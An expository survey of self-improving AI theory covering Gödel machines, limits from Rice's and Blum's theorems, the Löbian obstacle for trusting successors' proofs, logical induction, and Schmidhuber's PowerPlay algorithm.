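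### Useful rewrites that have no proof

Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof, but not that any of them concern rewrites that would improve a machine. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, is more relevant because it covers properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever labels a message as spam. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

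Suppose a machine must check that a faster spam filter always agrees with its current one before switching. Given a message of $n$ words, the new filter first runs some unrelated program $P$ for $n$ steps. If $P$ has stopped by then, the new filter gives the opposite verdict to the old one, and otherwise it gives the same verdict. The two filters always agree exactly when $P$ never stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so no algorithm can decide for every such pair of filters whether they always agree.

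With sound axioms, there is also some $P$ for which the quicker filter is a perfect replacement but this cannot be proved. If the axioms could prove agreement whenever two filters agree, a program could settle any case by going through all proofs and all messages in parallel until it found either a proof that the filters agree or a message on which they differ. No algorithm can do this for every $P$.

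Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem is about running times. For any computable function $r$, however fast it grows, there is a problem with the following property. Every program $p$ that solves it has a rival $q$ that also solves it, and

$$r(t_q(n)) \le t_p(n)$$

for all but finitely many input sizes $n$, where $t_p$ and $t_q$ are the running times. If $r(t) = 2^t$, then where the rival takes 100 steps, the original takes at least $2^{100}$. The rival has a rival of its own, and so on without end.

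Blum later proved that no algorithm can turn every program for such a problem into one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. If sound axioms could prove such a speed-up for every program in the series, a search through all proofs would be such an algorithm. So the machine must eventually reach a program that it can't provably speed up in this way, although much faster ones exist.

Schmidhuber accepts these limits and adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. The machine would then keep its first problem solver for its whole lifetime and waste the share of time it gave to proof search.

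### What a limited lifetime changes

Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem covers infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life will encounter only a limited number of events. If no message is longer than 10,000 words, running $P$ for 10,000 steps settles whether the two filters agree. Blum's theorem also matters much less, because the finitely many exceptions may include every input the machine will ever receive.

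Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. It rules out a method that works for all of them, but a programmer can still prove that a given sorting program sorts every list. Schmidhuber writes that if one takes Rice's notion of triviality to the extreme, only trivial improvements may be provably useful. This concedes more than the theorem requires. He argues more convincingly that people usually don't know in advance whether a problem solver can be provably improved. Researchers find out by trying, as a Gödel machine can.

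If the machine and its environment are predictable, a limited lifetime turns the logical problem into one of computing time, because the proofs can still be long. The machine could in principle answer any question about its next trillion cycles by working through them one at a time, but those cycles would be over by the time it finished.

### When the search costs more than the rewrite is worth

Suppose a machine runs at a billion cycles a second for three years and uses half its time for BIOPS, the proof search based on universal search. Each instruction in a proof technique is one of 32. If a technique with six instructions can produce the proof in about a million steps, the search takes up to 52 days. If the technique needs seven instructions, the search takes up to four and a half years, so the machine may stop running before it finds the proof.

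Even if a proof arrives in time, the search may lose more reward than the rewrite gains. Suppose the problem solver earns reward in proportion to its computing time, and the rewrite makes it 10% more productive and shuts down the searcher. The machine earns half as much as it would without a searcher until the proof is found, and 1.1 times as much afterwards. Over three years, the search increases total reward only if the proof arrives within about 182 days.

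The target theorem leaves out the reward lost to the proof search, because it compares only what happens after the proposed switch. A machine that finds the proof on day 1,000 is right to carry out the rewrite then, but it would have earned far more reward without a searcher. This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which doesn't cover whether the search was worth starting.

### Describing the machine and its surroundings

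Schmidhuber argues that any abstract model of hardware can be turned into axioms, and that assumptions about the environment can be too, since otherwise scientists could not publish papers about them. This is reasonable for hardware, but software is harder because the machine still has to derive what its code will do.

The environment is the main difficulty. Schmidhuber's options include favouring environments that are quick to compute and, more restrictively, assuming that the latest input always identifies the environment's complete state.

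A rewrite cannot be proved to be an improvement in every computable environment if it does worse in even one. For almost any rewrite that changes the machine's outputs, there is a computable environment that fits all observations so far but rewards the new outputs less than the old ones from now on. The axioms therefore have to exclude such environments or give them a low weight, and logic alone cannot determine which environments to treat this way.

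### A change to a neural network's weights

A hypothetical delivery robot in a city earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. A neural network with a billion weights controls its movements using camera images of 100 by 100 grey pixels. Training has produced a small candidate change to the weights, and the robot needs a proof that the change will raise its reward.

Logic alone hardly limits what the robot can prove about the network's choices. The network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each decision, so it always stops, and there are finitely many images. So the robot could in principle prove which movement each version of the network would choose for each image.

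Checking every image separately is already infeasible, because with 256 shades of grey there are more than $10^{24{,}000}$ possible images. The robot can run the network on one image and record the result as a theorem, but the theorem covers only that image. A general proof would need some regularity in the weights that lets a few steps cover a huge number of images. Training doesn't aim to produce such regularity, and a billion weights adjusted by trial and error may have very little of it.

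Even if an excellent theorem prover overcame this, and the robot could predict exactly how the new network would respond to every image, it still couldn't derive the reward. The reward depends on traffic, weather, locked gates and what people do when they see the robot coming, none of which can be worked out from the network alone.

The robot could rely on trials instead. Suppose the old network delivers 90% of parcels in 10,000 trials and the new one 94% in another 10,000. If all trials are independent and the environment never changes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, implies that a network no better than the old one would produce such a gap less than once in eight million comparisons of this size. With a further axiom about which success rates were likely beforehand, the robot could derive that the new weights have the higher expected reward. It would also have to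 show that switching now beats waiting for even better weights.

This proof would be short and would depend mostly on the axiom that the environment never changes. That axiom is false in a city, where roads close, customers move, and drivers may learn that the new network always gives way. The trials are still good evidence for the change, but the proof adds little to them beyond a precise statement of what the robot has assumed. The obstacle in this case is the missing description, which a faster computer or a better prover would not supply.

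### The attempts to build a Gödel machine

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber began with the much more modest problem of making a program that can reason about its own running code. They described their progress in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, published in the proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011). As far as they knew, nobody had yet built a full Gödel machine, and their own was unfinished.

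They found that the 2003 design was awkward to program. Its utility function adds up rewards over future time steps without representing the instructions that will run in those steps. The target theorem includes switchbit but not switchprog. It is also unclear how the machine stores its reward function and its model of the environment.

Their solution uses continuations. A continuation is an explicit description of what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run B, and depending on the result run C or D". If the next instruction has only one possible outcome, the utility of running continuation $c$ from state $s$ becomes

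$$u_{\bar s}(s, c) = E[r_{\bar s}(s)] + u_{\bar s}(s', c'),$$

where $s'$ and $c'$ are the state and the continuation after that instruction. The subscript $\bar s$ means that the utility and reward functions come from the present machine, as in the original design. The model of the environment comes from the imagined future state, since the machine may have learned more by then.

The new target theorem compares two continuations, one in which the machine waits until time $t$ and runs switchprog, and one in which it runs its scheduler as before. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest two ways to look for a proof. The machine can generate theorems until one has the right form, as in the original design. It can also start with a candidate, such as a standard compiler optimisation, and run both continuations on a copy of its state until it can show which is better or time runs out.

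Starting with a candidate narrows the search, but running the copy can't replace a proof in general. The copy contains only the machine's model of the environment, and a full run of the unchanged software would include all its future searching. The method works only where an argument about the two programs shows which is better without a full run.

The pair wrote a virtual machine to run a special language with commands for self-inspection. They also considered writing an interpreter for the language Scheme in Scheme itself. If one such interpreter runs inside another, a program can inspect and change everything about itself, though slowly. They eventually aimed to use assembly language, the processor's own instructions in readable form. A Gödel machine in assembly could improve ordinary compiled programs, but it would need axioms for the whole instruction set. *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine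 Implementation*, their chapter in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Wang and Goertzel, 2012), discusses nested interpreters again.

By October 2013 Steunebrink had Sleight, which included a compiler from Scheme. He told Muehlhauser that a running Sleight program can change both its own code and the list of routines it is executing.

Earlier researchers had imagined such systems as an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below. To change how it worked, a program would go up a floor. Steunebrink objected that if there is always another floor, nothing finally determines what the machine does. Sleight, which he called a "reflective bungalow", has a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. It goes up a floor by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and goes down by saving the current state and starting a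 new one.

Steunebrink considered the problem of inspecting and modifying running code to be solved, but he was still working on describing how Sleight executes instructions in a form that a Sleight program could reason about. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work for proofs about running code that contains the prover itself and has limited time and memory. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports that the system proved a rewrite would be useful and then carried it out.

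The 2011 paper claims that adding a proof searcher to an existing problem solver is "always harmless", because a computer twice as fast makes up for the time the searcher takes. But the faster computer could run the problem solver alone at twice the speed, so the searcher still takes time from it. On the three-year machine, the proof has to save at least that much time.

### From proof to experience

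Steunebrink was already working on a different approach, an architecture called AERA. The European HumanObs project, which partly funded the 2011 paper, also supported AERA. The architecture is based on a programming platform that Eric Nivel had largely developed, and it follows what Kristinn Thórisson calls constructivist AI, in which designers write a small initial program and the system grows from there by learning.

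Steunebrink gave Muehlhauser two reasons for this work. He thought that building a complex AI system by hand was very hard and a bad strategy anyway. He also doubted that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for it to become intelligent. A growing system might need long interaction with people, occasional tests like those children take at school, and corrections when it went wrong. He continued working on the Gödel machine too, which he described as hedging his bets.

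Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber developed the argument in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), which introduced the name "experience-based AI". They objected that researchers on self-improvement usually start with an agent and a proposed change that is already worked out, then ask whether the agent can prove the change is good. This leaves out where the proposal comes from and how to build an agent able to judge it.

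An experience-based system learns a description of its environment as it goes, so it doesn't need a complete one in advance. This addresses the delivery robot's main difficulty more directly than a better proof search would. But the system lacks the guarantee a proof would give, since a model that has predicted well so far can still fail when the environment changes. People also have to decide what to teach and when to intervene, which is work that Schmidhuber had wanted the Gödel machine to do for itself.

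This line of research still includes formal reasoning. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe Holon, a system meant to work out the properties of a whole from the properties of its parts. They argue that a system must be able to determine whether combining parts will preserve a desired property, and that this matters for safety.

### What the theorem provers of 2026 can do

Theorem provers have become far stronger since Steunebrink wondered how they would cope. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

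A prover that guesses well can avoid most of a blind search. The seven-instruction technique had a prior probability of $2^{-35}$. If a trained model raised that to $2^{-10}$, the same search would take about four seconds instead of four and a half years, not counting the time to run the model. The Gödel machine could use such a prover even if it made mistakes, because the machine adds only valid steps to a proof. But the proofs would have to be formal. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

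The computation needed for proof search is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2003, and it may no longer be an obstacle for some rewrites, plausibly including replacing a subroutine with a faster equivalent. But target theorems differ from most mathematical theorems because they concern a large program that is still running and must be proved before a deadline.

A stronger prover also makes it harder for the machine to prove that rewriting itself now is better than searching longer, because a better prover makes further search more valuable. If the prover is a neural network with billions of weights, it is difficult to put an upper limit on what that search will find.

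The improvement in theorem proving changes little for the delivery robot. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but it can't check whether the axioms describe the city. An AI system might help write better axioms, perhaps by studying traffic data or translating a processor manual into formal statements. Someone would then have to test those axioms against the world, by measurement rather than proof.

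### What a self-improving agent can get from its resources

A more capable prover also leaves the logical limits unchanged. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) considers an agent that may rewrite all its software, including the part that makes improvements. Here $A$ stands for the sources of answers the agent can consult, and $C(A)$ is the class of all yes-or-no tasks that some program could solve with their help, given unlimited time and memory. As long as the agent computes its rewrites from $A$, every task it learns to solve is already in $C(A)$. If it gains a new source of answers $E$, the limit becomes the class of tasks that a program could solve using $A$ and $E$ together.

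Adding a theorem prover that runs on an ordinary computer does not enlarge this class, because the prover is just another program. Adding a finite set of training data doesn't enlarge it either, because a programmer could have written the data into the software at the start. These additions may still save a vast amount of time, and Lu sets no limit on practical improvement.

Lu also asks when an agent that has learned a rule from a teacher can stop asking questions. In one example, the rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers. One adds the last two digits, and the other uses only the third digit from the end. They give different answers for 1. If the agent had asked about 1 instead of 6, the three answers would have identified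 the rule, and it could safely have stopped asking.

The agent can be certain only because it already knows what kind of rule to expect. If the fourth digit also mattered, the three answers would prove nothing about the number 8. This prior knowledge plays the same role as the environment axioms in a Gödel machine. Lu proves that no program using only $A$ can work out such a specification for every piece of code it might be given. Like the example of the two spam filters, the proof relies on the halting problem. For particular code, the specification may be easy to prove, as it is for a rule that visibly reads three digits.

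Lu's experiments compare the value of such knowledge with that of testing. They use rules with 8, 12 or 16 digits, and in one condition only 1% of the inputs come from the full range of possibilities. An agent that waits for random inputs to prove its rule can dismiss the teacher in 4.8% of 600 trials. An agent that uses a statistical test with a target error rate of at most 2% can do so in 90.7% of trials, with an average error afterwards of about 0.3%. An agent that knows which questions to ask reaches certainty every time by asking one question per digit.

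## Can a system prove that its successor's proofs can be trusted?

A hypothetical controller in a chemical plant can set a valve to any of 1,000 positions. It moves the valve only after proving from its axioms that the pressure in the tank will stay below a limit; otherwise it uses a safe default position. Before handing over to a successor, a faster program with the same axioms and rule, it must prove that the successor will also keep the pressure below the limit.

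The controller can't check the successor's decisions one by one, because they depend on readings that haven't arrived yet. It needs to prove in general that any position the successor proves safe is safe. The controller already acts on proofs from the same axioms, but no consistent system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic can prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

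### Löb's theorem

Let $S$ be such a system, and let $\Box A$ stand for "$S$ proves $A$". Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is that

$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } \Box A \to A, \text{ then } S \text{ proves } A.$$

$S$ can prove "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$" only when it can prove $A$ anyway. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself: "if $S$ proves $L$, then $A$". Assume that $S$ proves $\Box A \to A$.

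1. If $S$ proved $L$, it could also prove that it proves $L$, and the two together would give a proof of $A$. $S$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if $S$ proves $L$, then $S$ proves $A$".
2. With the assumption, this gives "if $S$ proves $L$, then $A$".
3. That sentence is $L$. So $S$ has proved $L$, and it can prove that it has done so.
4. From steps 2 and 3, $S$ proves $A$.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a machine-checked version of the theorem. If $A$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box A \to A$ means "$S$ is consistent", and the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

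Suppose position 700 of the valve would burst the tank. If the controller could prove, for every position, that a proof of safety guarantees safety, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that every position is safe, including 700.

Its programmers can't solve this by adding the axiom "everything this system proves is true", because a system that contains this axiom is inconsistent. They can add to $S$ the axiom that everything $S$ proves is true, but the result is a stronger system that can't prove the same about itself.

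The difficulty remains even if the length of proofs is limited, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and speed. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

### How the obstacle blocks a rewrite

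Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled self-modification with "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. Their agents take an action, including building a successor, only after proving that it achieves the goal.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, set out the argument for a slightly different agent. It has a default action and a component, the suggester, which may propose another action with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid. Suppose an agent with axioms $T$ considers a successor of the same design with axioms $T'$. The natural argument for approving it goes as follows:

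1. The successor's code shows that it will take either its default action or an action that $T'$ proves to be at least as good.
2. If $T'$ proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default.
4. The successor's default is at least as good as the agent's present default. (Fallenstein and Soares assume this about the environment.) The agent can therefore approve the successor.

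People who believe that $T$ is sound can use the first three steps to justify building the original agent. But the agent has to prove step 2 in $T$, and if $T'$ is the same as $T$, Löb's theorem implies that $T$ can't prove step 2 in general without also proving that every possible action is at least as good as the default.

### An assistant that proves and a successor that acts

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) gives an even simpler case. A machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the machine's formal system. The machine may act only if it has established $A$, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The report shows that $A$ is provable, but the machine can't conclude that $A$ is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

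The programmers can fix this by letting the machine treat "$A$ is provable" as permission for any action that $A$ would permit. A successor that acts on its own is a harder problem, because the machine has to guarantee in advance every judgement the successor will make. Weaver notes that one could forbid the successor to act at all, which for a self-modifying program might mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

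Weaver also shows that a system can prove that, for every number $n$, it can prove a statement $A(n)$, yet be unable to prove "$A(n)$ holds for every $n$". His example of $A(n)$ is "$n$ does not encode a proof of 0 = 1".

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can verify the consistency of its own derivations in a sense due to the mathematician David Hilbert, and that there is therefore no intrinsic logical barrier to self-verification. It accepts that a system can't prove the usual single statement of its consistency. The controller, however, needs a single statement that covers all the proofs its successor may ever write, and the paper doesn't appear to supply one. This is an inference from Weaver's example, since the paper does not discuss successors that act.

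### The procrastination paradox

Even if a better logic got around Löb's theorem and let an agent rely on its successors, that reliance could go wrong. Fallenstein and Soares give an example, which they call the procrastination paradox.

An agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it is fine to do nothing now. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

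The argument works in any logic that lets the agent place enough trust in the next version's reasoning. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't complete the argument because it can't prove that its later proofs will be true, so it presses the button if that is its default action. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the paradox in ZFC. Any attempt to remove the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

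### Successors with weaker axioms

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that everything $T_n$ proves is true. An agent with $T_7$ can approve a successor with $T_6$, which can approve one with $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the agent has $T_0$ and can't justify another in this way.

This gives the agent complete trust in its successor's proofs, whatever they are about, but it limits the number of rewrites. It also prevents the agent from putting off pressing the button forever. An agent that starts with $T_7$ could delay seven times and would then have to press it.

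Fallenstein and Soares find the countdown unsatisfactory. It may be less of a problem than they suggest for a machine with a limited life, since a designer could start from a number too large for the machine to use up in that time. This option, which they do not discuss, would still require stronger axioms at the start, and the machine could never approve a successor with axioms as strong as its own.

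Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory $T_n$ proves that the next one, $T_{n+1}$, is right about statements of a certain form. These are statements that a computation could refute after finitely many steps if they were false, such as "the pressure never exceeds the limit" in an environment that a computer can simulate. "Somebody will press the button eventually" is not of this form, because no finite wait can refute it.

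The restriction excludes many goals, but Fallenstein and Soares show that it leaves room for an important one. Suppose an agent maximises a sum of rewards between 0 and 1 in which later rewards count for less, so that the total possible reward is finite. After any given time, the agent can put an upper limit on everything still to come. It can then express "this action is at least as good as the default" as a claim about every finite stretch of time, which has the permitted form. If all the quantities are computable, the agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. It also can't fall into the procrastination paradox, because sound theories can't prove that somebody will press a button that nobody ever presses. (The last point is an inference from the soundness of the theories.)

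### A number that nobody specifies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed two constructions of their own. According to Weaver, both give an infinite series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and the ability to prove things never falls below a chosen level. One, parametric polymorphism, replaces the countdown's definite number with an unspecified constant.

Weaver's version shows how an unspecified number can help. He adds the term "assertible" to the agent's language. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect justification. The system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. It avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule for inferring $A$ from "$A$ is assertible".

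The first agent may act if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible $\kappa_1$ times over, that is, assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The second agent needs $\kappa_2$ layers, the third $\kappa_3$, and each number is one less than the number before:

$$\kappa_i = \kappa_{i+1} + 1.$$

When the second agent proves that an action meets its requirement, the first agent can conclude only that the result is assertible. This adds one layer, bringing the total to exactly $\kappa_1$, so the first agent may activate the second. All the agents use the same formal system.

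No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, since counting down from any such number reaches 0 after finitely many steps. The system is still consistent, because each proof uses only finitely many of the equations and ordinary numbers can satisfy those.

The agents can therefore continue for ever without weakening their axioms, but they now prove only that the goal is assertible to a depth with no definite value, not that it will be achieved. Weaver concedes that this solution is nonstandard, and says a standard one is unlikely unless someone fundamentally changes the problem.

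### Probabilities in place of proofs

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether agents gain much from insisting on proof, since proofs about their environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it for reasoning about a successor's source code, where an agent might want very high confidence.

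Using probabilities doesn't automatically avoid the paradoxes. Paul Christiano and others proposed a logic in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox arises in this logic in almost the same form.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. An algorithm is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

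Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. For example, if it assumes that next year it will give a statement a probability above 70%, its present probability for the statement under that assumption is at least about 70%. This kind of reliance on later reasoning, which the controller lacked, does not lead to a contradiction.

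A logical inductor also learns to give a high probability to the claim that its axioms yield no contradiction in proofs up to any computable length. Its probability that they never yield one stays below 1, even in the limit, because the axioms don't prove this.

A logical inductor gives no guarantee for any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could ruin all of its beliefs on day 23, for example by setting every probability to 0, and it would still count as a logical inductor. The theorem therefore wouldn't protect a machine deciding on day 23 whether to replace itself. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and it isn't designed to make decisions.

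*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results on this question, known as tiling, for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Another approach does not require proof and accepts changes based on test results. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical certificate.

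### Whether the obstacle applies to the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares say that it does. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent that has a suggester and, by default, remains a Gödel machine. The target theorem compares switching now with continuing unchanged, and they identify one difficulty on each side of that comparison.

A Gödel machine can't prove its own axioms consistent, so before switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it can't rule out that its successor will accept a harmful rewrite. It could switch to software with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

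The second is that the unchanged machine also acts on proofs from axioms whose consistency it can't prove. If the axioms were inconsistent, the machine could later prove anything and might happen to adopt the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that, because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any action is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

Their conclusion about continuing seems too strong, because the environment may limit what even a perfect policy could earn. In the lever example, switching was better than the most that continuing could earn, even with the best possible behaviour after a delay. That upper limit would hold even if a false proof had led the machine to that behaviour.

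To prove the value of switching, however, the machine must show that it will keep pressing the lever afterwards. If switchprog leaves the proof searcher in place, the machine must also show that no later proof will lead it to replace the lever routine with something worse. This is unnecessary if switchprog deletes the searcher, because there will be no later proofs. The obstacle may therefore make rewrites that end self-improvement easier to justify than those that continue it. Fallenstein and Soares do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the first difficulty they describe.

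This makes it harder to defend Schmidhuber's claim that one proof can cover all later self-modifications, because such a proof has to account for later proofs that the machine hasn't seen. The difficulty doesn't contradict his optimality theorem.

### Two ways to replace the prover

How much a machine must trust a new prover depends on what it will do with the prover's results. This is an inference from the arguments of Weaver and of Fallenstein and Soares, who do not make the point themselves, though Weaver comes close when he distinguishes an assistant that proves from a successor that acts.

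Suppose a Gödel machine can replace its prover with one that writes the same proofs at the same times but uses half the computing time, leaving the time saved for the problem solver. To justify the switch, the machine has to prove that the two provers give identical outputs and that the problem solver benefits from the extra time. It does not have to prove that the outputs are true, because any disaster a later proof leads to would happen with either prover and count equally against both.

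Löb's theorem does not prevent a machine from proving that its rewritten program will always agree with the old one, though such a proof can be hard for other reasons. Strictly identical outputs are also difficult to arrange, because later target theorems are about the machine's own code, which the rewrite has changed.

If a new prover finds the same proofs sooner than the old one, the machine also acts on them sooner, which helps if the theorems are true but may do harm if they are false. Schmidhuber gives a faster proof searcher as an example of a change that may be easy to justify, but even justifying this change can require some trust in future proofs.

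Suppose the new prover can reach conclusions that the old one would never have reached in the machine's lifetime, and the machine will act on them. The benefit comes from actions that the machine can't yet specify. The natural way to prove that these actions will help on balance is to prove that whatever the new prover proves is true. If the new prover uses the machine's present axioms, Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving this. If it uses additional axioms, the machine would have to justify those as well.

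Keeping the old proof checker doesn't solve the problem. The checker guarantees that every new conclusion follows from the old axioms, but the machine can't prove in general that whatever follows from them is true. It may succeed in special cases, for example if the environment limits the harm a wrong conclusion could do, or if the new prover handles only statements that weaker axioms can settle.

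A designer can avoid part of the problem by supplying the stronger prover at the start, so that the machine never has to justify installing it. The machine can then wait for each proof and check it before acting, as Weaver's machine does with its assistant's proofs. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* makes a related proposal that programs that inspect and modify themselves should attach a proof to every modification, so that properties of the whole system can be proved. A program that can't modify its checker never has to prove that a new checker is as trustworthy as the old one, but it also can't adopt a better one.

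## PowerPlay: inventing new tasks without losing old skills

PowerPlay normally keeps the same acceptance test, which avoids the problem of trusting a new one. The test requires only that a changed program gain a skill and keep its old ones, much less than the Gödel machine's target theorem requires. Schmidhuber wanted a method that would run on ordinary computers, where the constant factors that O() notation ignores determine whether a search finishes.

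Schmidhuber took the idea for PowerPlay from children's play. Babies set themselves small challenges, lose interest once they have mastered them, and may later use the skills for something else. In one of his earlier playful systems, developed between 1997 and 2002, two learners bet against each other on the results of experiments they had designed, and the success-story algorithm determined which changes to keep. Unlike the basic version of PowerPlay, that system could forget old skills.

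### The algorithm

The part that learns is the solver, which can be a program or a neural network. A task consists of an identifier that the solver can read and a fixed procedure for checking whether the solver has succeeded, usually with limits on its running time and size. At the start of round $i$, the system has a solver $s_{i-1}$ and the tasks $T_1, \ldots, T_{i-1}$. It then does the following:

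1. A search method produces a candidate program and runs it for a limited time.
2. The candidate computes a new task $T$ and a changed solver $q$.
3. The candidate tries to demonstrate that $s_{i-1}$ cannot solve $T$, and that $q$ can solve both $T$ and all the earlier tasks.
4. If the demonstration fails, the search moves on to another candidate. If it succeeds, the system stores $T$ as $T_i$ and $q$ as $s_i$, and the next round begins.

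The search method can be OOPS, which tries short and fast candidates first, or an evolutionary algorithm. A system that chooses its own task can often find an easy one, so searching for pairs of tasks and solvers need not be harder than searching for solvers alone.

A new task can also be to solve an old one in less time or with less memory. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum saving, since otherwise the system might spend round after round on tiny gains.

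### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the solver labels each whole number from 0 to 9 with a 0 or a 1, and at first it labels them all 0. Each task is to give a particular number a particular label. The table shows two candidates for each round.

| Round | New task | Changed solver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label 7 as 0 | No change | Rejected, because the old solver already does this |
| 1 | Label 7 as 1 | 1 for numbers from 7 up | Accepted |
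| 2 | Label 9 as 1 | No change | Rejected, because the old solver already does this |
| 2 | Label 3 as 1 | 1 for numbers from 3 up | Accepted, because 7 is still labelled 1 |
| 3 | Label 5 as 0 | 1 for numbers from 6 up | Rejected, because 3 is now labelled 0 |
| 3 | Label 5 as 0 | 1 for numbers from 3 up, except 5 | Accepted, because 3 and 7 are still labelled 1 |

In round 2, the system can't count 9 as a new task because the rule it learned for 7 already covers 9. Each new task therefore has to be one the solver can't already solve by generalising. The easiest rules soon run out, and by round 3 the solver needs an exception.

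PowerPlay protects only the tasks on its list. After round 2 the solver labelled 5 as 1, and round 3 reversed this without breaking any rule, because labelling 5 as 1 had never been a task. A solver can lose any ability that it acquired by generalising but never recorded as a task.

### Five ways to show that nothing is lost

The most general demonstration is a formal proof. The system stores axioms that describe how the solver computes, and the candidate looks for a proof that the new solver handles every task on the list and that the old one doesn't. Finding a proof can be quicker than running the solver on each task. A proof also avoids the Löbian obstacle, since the theorem concerns what one solver does on a finite list of tasks within fixed time limits. It doesn't need to show that later changes will be safe, because the fixed loop tests those separately.

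The simplest method is to retest the solver on every old task. If there are 1,000 tasks and each takes a second, a complete retest takes about 17 minutes, and a search may have to repeat it for many candidates.

A faster method is to record which tasks use each part of the solver. If a change affects only parts used by tasks 4 and 9, the system retests those two and the new one. PowerPlay tends to find changes that affect few tasks anyway, because it accepts the first pair of new task and solver change that passes, and pairs that need little retesting pass sooner.

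The system can also freeze old code and allow only additions, as OOPS does. In an extreme version, each task's number calls a separate new subprogram, and the task is solved if the output differs from all earlier outputs. Old tasks then never need retesting, but the solver can't solve a new task by generalising from an old one, because each runs its own code.

None of these methods is enough by itself when the world changes between tests. If a robot has learned to open a door and someone then replaces the handle, the new handle might cause a failed retest. PowerPlay therefore records the robot's inputs and actions when it first solves a task. It later feeds the same inputs to the changed solver and checks that the solver produces the same actions. This often takes less effort than repeating the task, but it shows only that the behaviour is unchanged, so a robot could pass the test and still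 be unable to open the door. The replay also rejects a solver that has found a better way to open the old door, because its actions differ from the recording. Schmidhuber accepts this, since the system usually can't determine whether a faster result came from skill or luck.

### Variant II and the probabilistic variants

The basic rule gives every old task a veto. Variant II replaces this with a total cost, for example

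$$Cost(s, \mathcal{T}) = L(s) + \alpha \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \left[\, t'_s(T) - r(T) \,\right].$$

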